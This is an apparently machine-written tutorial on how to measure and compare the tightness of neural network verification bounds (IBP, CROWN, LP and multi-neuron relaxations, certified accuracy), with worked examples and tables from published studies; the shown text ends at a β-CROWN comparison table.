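# How to measure and compare the tightness of neural network verification bounds

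## What a bound on a network's output is and what "tighter" means

A neural network classifier scores each possible class for an input, such as an image, and returns the class with the highest score. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it return the wrong class. Attack programs search for such changes, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight that withstood an attack of 200 steps with ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network classify the digit as a two.

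A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a given set. Most verifiers do this by computing a bound, a number that the network's output provably cannot cross for any input in that set. A bound is tighter the closer it is to the output's true maximum or minimum, and a tighter bound lets the verifier prove more. Verifiers differ widely in how tight their bounds are and how much computation they need, and the usual ways of comparing them do not always rank the same verifier first.

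### The robustness question

The property researchers study most is local robustness. A network is locally robust around an input it classifies correctly if it returns the same class for every input in the box formed by changing each value (the brightness of each pixel, say) by at most some radius ε.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct classification. The true minimum margin, m*, is the smallest margin anywhere in the box, and the input is robust exactly when m* is positive. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) pose the problem in this form and note that it is NP-complete for the common networks described below, so every known exact method can take time exponential in the size of the network.

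Most verifiers compute a proven lower bound L on m* rather than m* itself. If L is positive, m* is positive too, which proves that the network is robust in the box. If L is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may fail somewhere in the box, or m* may be positive and L too low. Only a misclassified input, which is what an attack searches for, shows that the network is not robust.

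*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it claims to have proved is true, and complete if it can also prove every true property. In practice, a complete verifier proves or disproves every property, given enough time and exact arithmetic. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property because its bound is too loose.

Soundness and tightness are separate properties. A lower bound of minus one million is useless for most networks but still sound. A claimed lower bound of 0.5 is unsound if m* is 0.4, however tight it looks. Similarly, the proof checker in *TorchLean* (2026) can accept a bound looser than the one it recomputes, but not a tighter one without further proof.

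### Four ways to get a bound

The standard examples use networks that alternate between taking weighted sums and applying the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each neuron. Weighted sums are easy to bound, but ReLU can be harder. If a neuron's input z can only be positive, or only negative, its ReLU acts as a straight line, and bounding it loses no accuracy. If z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the ReLU bends inside that range, and the neuron is called "unstable".

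Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs the least computation of any method. It passes a separate range for each neuron through the network. For a weighted-sum layer with weights W and offsets b, it turns the midpoint μ of the incoming ranges into Wμ + b and the half-width r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends of the range. Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. However, its bounds loosen exponentially with depth, according to *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024).

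Linear bound propagation, the family that includes CROWN and DeepPoly, tracks how neurons depend on one another. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line, u(z − l)/(u − l), joins the two ends of the curve, and the lower line is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. Starting from the margin, the method replaces each neuron by one of its lines, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the input remains, and there is a simple formula for the minimum of that function over a box. Drawing the lines requires l and u for every hidden neuron, and CROWN gets these intermediate bounds by repeating the procedure at each layer. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, measured 0.25 seconds per image for CROWN and 0.006 for IBP on the same small digit classifier and graphics card.

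A linear programming (LP) relaxation keeps more constraints. For each unstable ReLU with output y, it requires y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These three inequalities define a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the curve. A general-purpose solver then minimises the margin over all the triangles at once. The most thorough version also solves two linear programs for each hidden neuron to find the intermediate bounds. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) timed an LP verifier at about 47 minutes per image on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, compared with 5.6 seconds for DeepPoly. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to study such relaxations.

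Complete verification removes the approximation. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each unstable ReLU a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is inactive and 1 when it is active, and the solver searches the combinations. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron's input being positive or negative, computes a bound for each case that is quick to compute, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. With s unstable neurons there can be 2^s cases in the worst case, so thirty such neurons allow more than a billion (*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, 2026). Good, quickly computed bounds let the verifier discard most of these cases early. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification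 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A complete verifier that runs out of time returns no verdict, so the quality of its bounds still matters.

### One network worked through

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show these methods disagreeing. Let its margin be

m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −ε and ε.

For any x, one of the two ReLUs is zero and the other equals |x|. The margin is therefore 1 − |x|, which is smallest at the two ends of the range, so m* = 1 − ε.

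IBP bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron's input x lies between −ε and ε, so its output lies between 0 and ε. The second neuron's input −x has the same range as x, so its output also lies between 0 and ε. To get a lower bound on the margin, IBP subtracts the largest possible value of each output from 1, which gives L = 1 − ε − ε = 1 − 2ε.

The triangle relaxation has l = −ε and u = ε for both neurons. Its upper inequalities read

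ReLU(x) ≤ (x + ε)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + ε)/2.

Adding the two cancels x and leaves ε on the right-hand side. So the margin is at least 1 − ε, which equals m*. Linear bound propagation gives the same lower bound here, because this calculation uses only the upper lines.

| Radius ε | True minimum m* | L from intervals | L from the triangle relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
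| 1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

At radius 0.4 both methods prove robustness, even though the intervals are loose. At 0.6 only the triangle relaxation succeeds. At 1.2 the network is not robust, so no sound method could prove that it is. A bound of −0.2 occurs both at 0.6, where the network is robust, and at 1.2, where it is not, so a negative L does not show whether the network is robust.

The interval loss comes from treating the two ReLUs as independent. Both can reach ε, but only at opposite ends of the range, so IBP subtracts two maxima that cannot occur at the same x. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which interval arithmetic bounds x − x by the range from −1 to 1 for x between 0 and 1. Splitting the range at zero removes the loss in our case. If x is non-negative, the second ReLU is always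 zero and intervals give 1 − ε. The other half works the same way, so a complete verifier could reach m* with one split and interval arithmetic alone.

Rewriting the example network can shrink the loss almost to nothing but cannot remove it. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers any network whose margin, like 1 − |x|, is positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. It proves that no such ReLU network, whatever its shape, lets intervals prove the correct sign at all three points for every radius below 1.

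The triangle relaxation is exact in the example because the margin is a concave function of a single input, but with two inputs it can be inexact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows this for max(x, y), which a network can compute as y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the relaxation gives 3/2. A margin of 1.2 − max(x, y) computed this way would have m* = 0.2, but the relaxation would give −0.3. The paper also proves that the relaxation is not exact for any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y).

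### When one method is tighter than another

For a single input and radius, the higher of two sound lower bounds is tighter. Comparing two methods is harder because one is indisputably tighter than the other only if its bound is at least as tight in every case, which we call dominance.

Some methods dominate others by construction. The LP relaxation keeps both lower lines of each ReLU, while linear bound propagation keeps one line below and one above. With the same intermediate bounds, the LP therefore minimises over a smaller region and can never return a lower value. The symbolic intervals in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) likewise dominate plain intervals, because they carry linear expressions through the network and plain intervals are the special case that drops those expressions. Another way to guarantee dominance is to take the larger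 of two valid lower bounds, which is itself a valid lower bound. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues keep the better of their own bound and the interval bound at every neuron.

CROWN is at least as tight as IBP in the running example, but not on every network. Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN is always at least as tight as IBP if its lines are chosen suitably. CROWN's default rule picks whichever lower line, 0 or z, encloses the smaller area. When it picks z, the line falls below zero for negative inputs, while IBP's lower limit stays at zero. On a photograph classifier trained specifically to have good interval bounds, IBP gave a mean lower bound of 2.13. Linear bound propagation with the default rule gave about −246,000, using a variant that needs less memory because full CROWN did not fit. Keeping the lower line at zero for every unstable neuron raised the mean bound to 2.13, slightly above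 IBP's before rounding. On a normally trained digit classifier, the default rule was usually the tighter of the two rules.

Network depth can also reverse which of two methods gives tighter bounds. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) compares CROWN with a new method that, on the paper's architecture, returns the same bounds as IBP. CROWN's bounds were tighter at two and three layers and looser at six and eight.

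Methods that take more computation do not reliably perform better either. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a fast propagation method, FastC2V, whose upper inequality for a neuron uses each of the neuron's inputs and not only their sum. On six of seven networks, it proved more images robust than the LP relaxation did. On the nine-layer network, for example, it proved 392 robust against 307, and took about a minute per image instead of 47 minutes. On the seventh network, the LP relaxation proved more, 743 against 691. Similarly, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran several complete verifiers on 79 networks and found none that was best on every problem.

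When neither method dominates, comparing them requires a summary over many cases, and the choice of summary can decide the result. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) averages the difference between two methods' lower bounds over the training examples and counts a positive average as tighter. This is a reasonable measure, but it can rank methods differently from a count of the inputs each one proves robust. Suppose method A returns 0.9 and −0.1 on two inputs, and method B returns 0.2 on both. A has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.2, but proves only one input robust, while B proves both.

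Anyone comparing verifiers has to choose whether to measure bound values, the width of the output range, the share of inputs proved robust, or the largest radius at which a proof succeeds. They also need a reference value, and because m* is usually unknown, they have to use another method's bound or an attack result instead. The comparison also depends on the time and hardware budget, since one method may take a minute and another most of an hour, and on each method's settings, such as CROWN's choice of lower line. It depends too on the test cases, which vary in network, depth, training method and radius, and on the scoring rule that turns the results into a ranking. VNN-COMP fixes some of these choices by defining each test case as a network, a property and a time limit. Outside the competition, König and colleagues found no commonly agreed evaluation protocol, and they found several methods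 that were claimed to be state of the art but had never been compared directly with each other.

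## Measuring tightness by bound values and output widths

The most direct measure of tightness is the lower bound L itself. For one input and one radius, the looseness of a bound is

m* − L,

which is zero when the bound is exact. Comparing two verifiers on the same case does not require m*, because the difference in their looseness is just the difference between their values of L. With more than two classes there is one margin for each wrong class, and L is the smallest of the lower bounds on those margins.

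Some properties concern an output's whole range, such as a controller's steering command, and researchers then often report the output width. If a verifier proves that an output lies between y_low and y_high, the width is w = y_high − y_low. If an exact solver has also found the true range, of width w*, the relative overestimate is

(w − w*) / w*.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, give a small example in which the true range is 0.127 to 0.392 and the computed range is 0.039 to 0.495. The computed width of 0.456 overestimates the true width of 0.265 by 72%. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), IBP gives a range of −56 to 32 for a network whose true range is −33.0 to 18.89, which overestimates the width by 70%. If no exact solver finishes, the range of sampled outputs can be used instead of the true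 range, but it is usually too narrow, which makes the verifier's bounds look looser than they are.

Width depends on both ends of the range, while a property often depends on only one. Suppose the output of that second network has to stay below 40. The interval range proves this because its upper end is 32. Another method might return −34 to 41, which is 13 units narrower but doesn't prove the property.

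### Separate and joint bounds

Exact output ranges can still give a useless margin bound. For example, a network with outputs y1 = x + 1 and y2 = x, for x between −1 and 1, always has a margin y1 − y2 of 1. A verifier that bounds the outputs separately can find their exact ranges, which are 0 to 2 for y1 and −1 to 1 for y2. Subtracting the largest y2 from the smallest y1 then gives a lower bound of only −1 on the margin, because those two values occur at opposite ends of the input range.

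*Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to append a layer that subtracts one class score from the other and to bound that layer's output. Linear bound propagation then cancels x and returns 1. IBP also returns 1 if the verifier merges the subtraction into the preceding weighted sum, where the two weights on x cancel, but it still returns −1 if the subtraction stays a separate layer. If one verifier bounds the margin jointly and another bounds the outputs separately, the difference between their results therefore partly reflects how people set up the problem.

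### Units and normalisation

Multiplying all of a network's outputs by 10 multiplies every margin, bound and width by 10 but changes no classification or verdict. An average width over several networks therefore depends mostly on the networks with the largest outputs, and a gap of 0.5 between two verifiers' bounds may be large on one network and trivial on another.

Dividing by a quantity in the same units removes this problem. Two examples are w / w_IBP, where w_IBP is the interval width, and L / m(x0), where m(x0) is the clean margin, meaning the margin at the unchanged input x0. Both ratios stay the same when the outputs are rescaled.

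The interval ratio hides how loose the intervals are. Suppose that on a deep network IBP gives a width of 1,000,000, another method gives 10,000, and the true width is 2. The ratio is 0.01, which looks excellent for a bound that proves almost nothing. On a shallow network with widths of 4, 3 and 2.9 the ratio is 0.75, although the second method is nearly exact. Networks trained to have good interval bounds push the ratio towards 1 for every method. (The relative gap between interval bounds and tighter ones has another use, as a rough indication of how hard a test case is.)

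Dividing L by the clean margin keeps its sign, so a positive ratio still means a proof, but the ratio mixes the looseness of the bound with the fragility of the network. In the network from the previous section, with margin 1 − |x| around x0 = 0, the clean margin is 1. At radius 1.2 the triangle relaxation is exact and its ratio is −0.2, while at radius 0.4 the IBP bound is 0.4 too low but has a higher ratio of 0.2. The ratio is therefore fair between two methods on the same input and radius, but not across radii or networks. Inputs with small clean margins can also dominate an average, because an input with a clean margin of 0.01 and a bound of −0.5 contributes −50 to the total.

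### Area and volume around an activation

Other measures look inside the network, at the region that a relaxation draws around each activation function. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, and the verifier encloses the activation between an upper line h_U and a lower line h_L, the area of the region is

A = ∫ (h_U(z) − h_L(z)) dz, from l to u.

The gap between two straight lines changes at a constant rate, so this area equals (u − l) times the gap at the midpoint of the range. For an unstable ReLU with lower line αz, it comes to

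A = (u − l)(u − α(u + l)) / 2.

The area is linear in α, so it is smallest at α = 0 or α = 1 (or the same at every α, if u = −l). CROWN's default smallest-area rule therefore only has to compare those two slopes. DeepPoly uses the same rule, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) defines a different quantity, the largest vertical gap between the two lines, and uses it to separate stable neurons from unstable ones. For a ReLU this gap is the larger of α|l| and (1 − α)u. Used as a measure of tightness, it would favour a different relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 2:

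| Lower slope α | Area | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Minimising the area gives a slope of 1, and minimising the largest gap gives a slope of 2/3. Neither choice depends on what the later layers do with the neuron's output.

Area also depends on how a neuron is scaled, even when the scaling doesn't affect the network's output. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the network's output stays the same, but the neuron's input range becomes 10 times as wide and the area 100 times as large.

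For a function of two variables the lines become planes and the area becomes a volume. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, work with recurrent networks, which process sequences and multiply pairs of activations together. For inputs x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, they give the volume between the two planes as

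V = (u_x − l_x)(u_y − l_y) × height,

where the height is the gap between the planes at the centre of the rectangle. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same reduction to the midpoint for blocks that combine ReLU with taking a maximum.

Tilting a plane about its centre changes its height at the corners but leaves the volume unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted sum, α × height + (1 − α) × tilt, where the tilt term adds up how far the planes' corners lie above or below their centres. They tried every α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and 0.674 gave the highest average margin bound. If volume alone were the best guide, the best α should have been 1. The exact value means little elsewhere, since the tilt term sums over eight corners and the height is a single gap.

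### Why the tightest neurons need not give the tightest network

Area, volume and largest gap are all neuron-wise measures, which judge the relaxation of each activation on its own. A network-wise measure judges a set of relaxations by the output bound they produce together. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, give a small example in which the two disagree. It uses the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped activation that rises from 0 to 1. Their numbers correspond to the margin

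m(x) = 7σ(x1 + x2) − σ(x1 − x2), for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1.

Both sigmoids have inputs between −2 and 2. One relaxation uses the parallel lines with the smallest area between them, which are 0.055 apart. Another uses the tangents at the two ends of the range. These tangents are about 0.34 apart, so they enclose roughly six times the area. A third relaxation chooses the lines for the network as a whole.

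| Relaxation of the two sigmoids | Computed range of the margin |
|---|---|
| Smallest area | −0.079 to 6.073 |
| Tangents at the ends | 0.177 to 5.817 |
| Chosen for the whole network | 0.307 to 5.693 |

The relaxation with the smallest area is the only one that fails to prove robustness. The true minimum is about 0.334, at x1 = x2 = −1, where the first sigmoid's input is −2, the end of its range. The sigmoid equals 0.119 there and the small-area lower line is at 0.064, a difference that the weight of 7 turns into a loss of 0.39. The second sigmoid's input at the same point is 0, the middle of its range, where the small-area upper line is only 0.027 above the curve and the end tangent is 0.17 above it. The best choice is therefore end tangents for the first sigmoid and small-area lines for the second, which loses only 0.027. The two neurons have the same shape and input range, so a rule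 that uses only those properties would treat them alike and miss this choice.

Zhang and colleagues call a relaxation network-wise tightest if, among all relaxations with one line above and one below each activation, it gives the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound on every output. They prove that a relaxation that is tighter by this definition can verify everything a looser one can. But the definition and the robustness condition in their proof both bound each output separately. A relaxation could therefore be network-wise tightest and still give a lower bound of −1 on the margin in the earlier example with outputs x + 1 and x. Applying the definition to the margin, as their own small example does, avoids this.

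Finding the network-wise tightest lines is tractable with one hidden layer, where Zhang and colleagues use gradient descent. With more layers the problem is non-convex, since the lines in one layer determine the input ranges in the next. Verifiers can still search for good lines without finding the best ones. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, fix a slope s for the upper line of an activation f and compute the offset

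b(s) = max (f(z) − sz), for z between l and u,

which makes the line valid for any slope. Their verifier then adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final output bound directly. It proved up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods. That is the largest gain they found, and some of it may come from better handling of unusual activation functions and not from the change of objective.

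Neuron-wise choices are enough in one case, when each input has weights of a single sign in the first layer and all later weights are non-negative. The neurons then rise or fall together, so they all reach their minimum at the same corner of the input box, and only the lines' values at the ends of each range matter. Zhang and colleagues prove that lines that are exact at the ends, with the smallest area otherwise, are network-wise tightest for such networks. The theorem covers the range of each output but not generally the margin, because subtracting one output from another puts a negative weight in the last layer.

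Their tool NeWise, which uses these lines, gave the largest average certified radius on all 22 sigmoid networks they tested with non-negative weights. The certified radius is the largest radius at which a verifier proves an input robust. On networks with both positive and negative weights, NeWise was best on all 11 convolutional networks, but its radii were 5 to 12% smaller than those of two rival verifiers on all nine fully connected ones. They suggest that convolutional networks behave more like monotone ones because they reuse weights across an image.

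### The study of 20 sigmoid networks

The same paper tested whether the existing neuron-wise rules pick out a consistently better verifier. Zhang and colleagues took 20 sigmoid networks from public benchmarks, drew 100 random images for each, and averaged the certified radius. VeriNet chooses lines by area. DeepCert uses a finer set of cases, in one of which the upper line is a tangent parallel to the lower line. RobustVerifier uses a Taylor expansion at the midpoint, and it came last on every network. VeriNet had the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert on seven:

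| Images | VeriNet best | DeepCert best |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3×50, 3×100, 3×200, 5×100, CNN 3-2, CNN 4-5, CNN 5-5, CNN 8-5 | 6×500, CNN 3-4, CNN 6-5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3×50, 5×100, CNN 5-5 | CNN 4-5, CNN 6-5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3×50, CNN 3-2 | 5×100, CNN 6-5 |

Here 3×50 means a fully connected network with three layers of 50 neurons, and CNN 3-2 means a convolutional network with three layers and two filters per layer. The results show no obvious pattern by network size or type, except that DeepCert was ahead on the six-layer convolutional network for all three sets of images.

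The wins are narrow, with VeriNet and DeepCert never differing by more than 3% and differing by less than 1% on most networks. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a small difference in averages reflects large differences on individual images, but some of the wins still look fragile. On the 3×50 network for CIFAR-10, VeriNet leads by 0.0046 to 0.0045, but in a later experiment in the same paper, with a different choice of images, DeepCert leads by less than half a percent. The results are stronger evidence that neither rule dominates than that VeriNet is tighter.

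To find out why the order changes, Zhang and colleagues compared the intermediate bounds of the two verifiers neuron by neuron. If a neuron's range has width w_V under VeriNet and w_D under DeepCert, the relative difference in width is

(w_V − w_D) / w_D,

which is negative when VeriNet's range is narrower. They plotted it for two networks with five hidden layers. On the network where VeriNet had the larger radius, most of the values were negative from the second layer to the output, with one layer as an exception. On the network where DeepCert had the larger radius, the values rose above zero layer by layer. So the verifier with narrower ranges inside the network was also the one that proved more, which the area of the relaxations had not predicted. But this is a pattern from two networks, and the ranges near the output are almost the final result already.

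They also plotted the lower and upper ends, using formulas such as (l_V − l_D) / l_D, which are harder to interpret. If VeriNet's lower end is −1 and DeepCert's is −2, VeriNet is tighter but the formula gives −0.5. If the lower ends are 2 and 1, VeriNet is again tighter but the formula gives +1. A denominator near zero also makes the ratio very large in magnitude. Dividing by the width avoids both problems. It also cancels the rescaling of hidden neurons, unless raw widths are averaged first.

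According to Wu and colleagues, the widths of a layer's input ranges matter so much partly because the verifier draws its bounding lines over those ranges. Suppose a sigmoid's input z stays between −1 and 1, but the verifier has proved only that it stays between −2 and 2. The upper tangent at 2 has a value of 0.57 at z = −1, where the sigmoid is 0.27. The tangent at 1, which would be valid on the true range, has a value of 0.34 there. The looser line then widens the ranges in the next layer, which makes the lines there looser as well.

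DualApp uses sampling or gradient descent to estimate a range that lies inside the true one, and chooses a line's slope from that estimate. It still uses the proved range to keep the line valid. On a benchmark of 84 networks, this improved the verification result by up to 71%. Its lines can have a larger area over the proved range and still give a better bound, so summing areas over proved ranges can rank the better lines as worse. Areas from two verifiers are also not comparable unless both use the same l and u for each neuron.

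### Whether smaller volumes give better bounds

Relaxing each neuron separately limits how tight a bound can be, whatever lines the verifier chooses. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how constraints that link several neurons get past this limit. The ideal region for a group of neurons is their convex hull, the smallest convex region containing every possible combination of their inputs and outputs. Computing it exactly is slow, so verifiers enclose it in a simpler region, and researchers compare the volumes of these enclosing regions. *Boosting Multi Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) also uses estimated volumes to decide which neurons to group.

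In *ReLU Hull Approximation*, Ma, Li and Bai (2024) measured volume by drawing random points in a box and counting the share that fell inside the region:

volume ≈ points inside the region / all points drawn.

They compared their method, WraLU, with the one in PRIMA, an established multi-neuron verifier. A variant called WraLUX runs WraLU with two orderings of the neurons and keeps the intersection. Their mean volumes on one set of random test regions were:

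| Region | 2 neurons | 3 neurons | 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 0.002668 | 0.000074 | 0.000002 |
| WraLUX | 0.003129 | 0.000113 | 0.000005 |
| WraLU | 0.003515 | 0.000152 | 0.000008 |
| PRIMA's method | 0.006340 | 0.000306 | 0.000012 |
| Separate triangles | 0.009028 | 0.001131 | 0.000152 |

They then put the new regions into PRIMA and counted how many of 100 images it proved robust. On a small digit classifier with groups of four neurons, smaller regions proved more images robust. They proved 44 images robust with separate triangles, 60 with PRIMA's own regions, 62 with WraLU and 63 with WraLUX. The sizes of these gains did not match the reductions in volume. Replacing triangles with PRIMA's regions cut the volume by a factor of about 13 and added 16 images, while replacing PRIMA's regions with WraLUX cut it by a factor of 2.4 and added three.

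Across more networks, even the order was unreliable. Ma and colleagues compared PRIMA's regions with WraLU's on ten standard networks, with two group sizes each, and on 12 larger networks. Of these 32 settings, WraLU verified more images in 13, the same number in 13 and fewer in six. It did best on the larger networks, verifying more images on eight and fewer on one.

The shape of the region cannot explain some of the cases where WraLUX verifies fewer images than WraLU. The WraLUX region lies inside the WraLU region by construction, so with the same neuron groups and input ranges, an exact solver would never get a worse bound from it. Yet in one setting with groups of five, WraLUX verified 66 images and WraLU verified 71. On a large convolutional network for handwritten letters, WraLU added 17 images to the 52 that DeepPoly verifies alone, and WraLUX added none. Ma and colleagues attribute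 this second result to numerical problems in solving very large linear programs, and count the affected images as failures. Comparing the volumes of the regions would not reveal these problems.

*WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) extended the approach to other activations, including the sigmoid and maximum functions. Its regions were on average 150 times tighter than those from PRIMA's method by the paper's own precision measure, and it verified up to 20 more images out of 100 than PRIMA did. This gain in verified images is substantial and consistent with the difference in volume, but its size could not have been predicted from the factor of 150.

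Geometry explains part of the mismatch. A region for four neurons has eight dimensions, one for each input and each output. Shrinking it by 5% in every direction reduces its volume by about a third, which is roughly the difference between PRIMA's method and WraLU in the table. The output bound depends on how far the region extends in one direction, and that distance may change by 5% or not at all. Volumes for groups of different sizes are not comparable, because their regions have different numbers of dimensions.

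Even perfect hulls would not settle the matter. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that using the exact hull of every layer can still leave an arbitrarily large error at the output. A network that computes |x| twice shows how this happens. Its first hidden layer computes |x| and also passes x on, its second computes |x| again from x, and the margin is

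0.5 + |x| (second layer) − |x| (first layer) = 0.5.

For x between −R and R, the pairs of x and |x| that the first layer outputs form a V. Their convex hull fills in the V, so it includes the point where x is 0 and the first layer's |x| is R. No real input produces that pair, but a method that handles one layer at a time cannot exclude it, and the lower bound becomes 0.5 − R. At R = 10 the bound is −9.5, although the margin is always 0.5 and each layer's hull is as small as possible.

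## Measuring tightness by certified accuracy and certified radius

Many papers report no bound values at all and count proofs instead. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a fixed radius ε:

certified accuracy at ε = (correctly classified inputs with L > 0) / (all test inputs).

Certified accuracy, unlike a bound value, does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. It can also be used with complete verifiers that return a verdict but no number. If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy cannot exceed the share of inputs on which the network is correct and robust.

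### What the threshold discards

Certified accuracy uses only the sign of each bound, so it can disagree with the average bound. Suppose method A returns lower bounds of 0.1 and −5 on two inputs, and method B returns −0.1 and −0.2. A has the higher certified accuracy (50% versus 0%), but B has the higher average bound (−0.15 versus −2.45). Someone who needs a proof from a single run should prefer A, but someone who plans to add branch and bound might prefer B, because a few splits could lift −0.1 above zero and −5 would probably need many more.

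The choice of radius decides whether a difference in tightness shows up at all. In the earlier network with margin 1 − |x|, intervals give a bound of 1 − 2ε and the triangle relaxation gives 1 − ε:

| Radius ε | L from intervals | L from the triangle relaxation | Difference | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | both |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | triangle only |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | neither |

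The gap between the bounds grows steadily with the radius, but the methods' certified accuracies differ only at radii between 0.5 and 1. At a radius of 1.2, where the bounds are furthest apart, the certified accuracies are equal again.

Every test input has its own window of this kind. If one method dominates the other, the difference in their certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose window contains ε. This difference is small when ε is so small that both methods can verify nearly every input, or so large that neither can verify any.

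The useful range of radii can be narrow. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, ran α,β-CROWN on ten small digit classifiers. Mean certified accuracy was 81.6% at a radius of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, for images distorted by shearing, the number of proofs fell from 76 out of 100 to 4 when the size of the distortion doubled.

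The share of cases proved falls more gently in *FocusBranch* (2026), where ε is the number of pixels that may change. The verifier proved 99.8% of the candidate cases at three pixels, 98.8% at four and 86.6% at five. But only the three-pixel figure includes two networks with especially loose bounds, so the fall would probably be steeper if all three figures covered the same networks. In all three examples, a comparison at one radius could easily miss a difference that is clear at the next radius.

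### Which inputs count

Papers also divide the number of inputs proved robust by different totals. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the number of inputs in the dataset. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses the first 100 images that the network classifies correctly. The total can also include only the inputs that survive an attack.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack fails on 600 of those. Verifier A proves 480 images robust and verifier B proves 510:

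| Denominator | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 images | 48.0% | 51.0% | 3.0 points |
| 900 classified correctly | 53.3% | 56.7% | 3.3 points |
| 600 that survive the attack | 80.0% | 85.0% | 5.0 points |

When methods are compared on the same network and images, the choice of denominator changes the size of the difference between their scores but never their ranking. Comparisons across papers are riskier because the denominators may differ, so 48% in one paper and 53% in another may represent the same 480 proofs.

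Of the three percentages, the attack-filtered one is the most informative about the verifier, because it leaves out inputs that no sound verifier could prove. Every robust input survives every attack, so A proves at least 80% of the robust inputs. However, the percentage depends on the attack, and a stronger one that leaves only 520 survivors would raise A's score from 80% to 92% without changing any bound. Two attack-filtered scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of surviving inputs. Reporting all four counts (tested, correct, surviving and proved) lets readers compute any of the three percentages.

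A researcher can save time by not running the verifier on inputs that an attack has already broken, while still counting those inputs in the denominator of certified accuracy.

### The β-CROWN comparison

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, did both of these things carefully in most of their comparisons. β-CROWN extends CROWN so that its bounds take account of the case splits in branch and bound, and it became part of α,β-CROWN. To compare it with incomplete verifiers, they stopped the branch and bound early and used the same 1,000 images and the same radii as earlier papers. Some of their percentages were:

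| Network | CROWN/DeepPoly | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 16.0 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| MNIST 8×100 | 18.2 | 36.9 | 38.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 15.8 | 34.7 | 43.6 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.1 | 24.5 | – | 24.8 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

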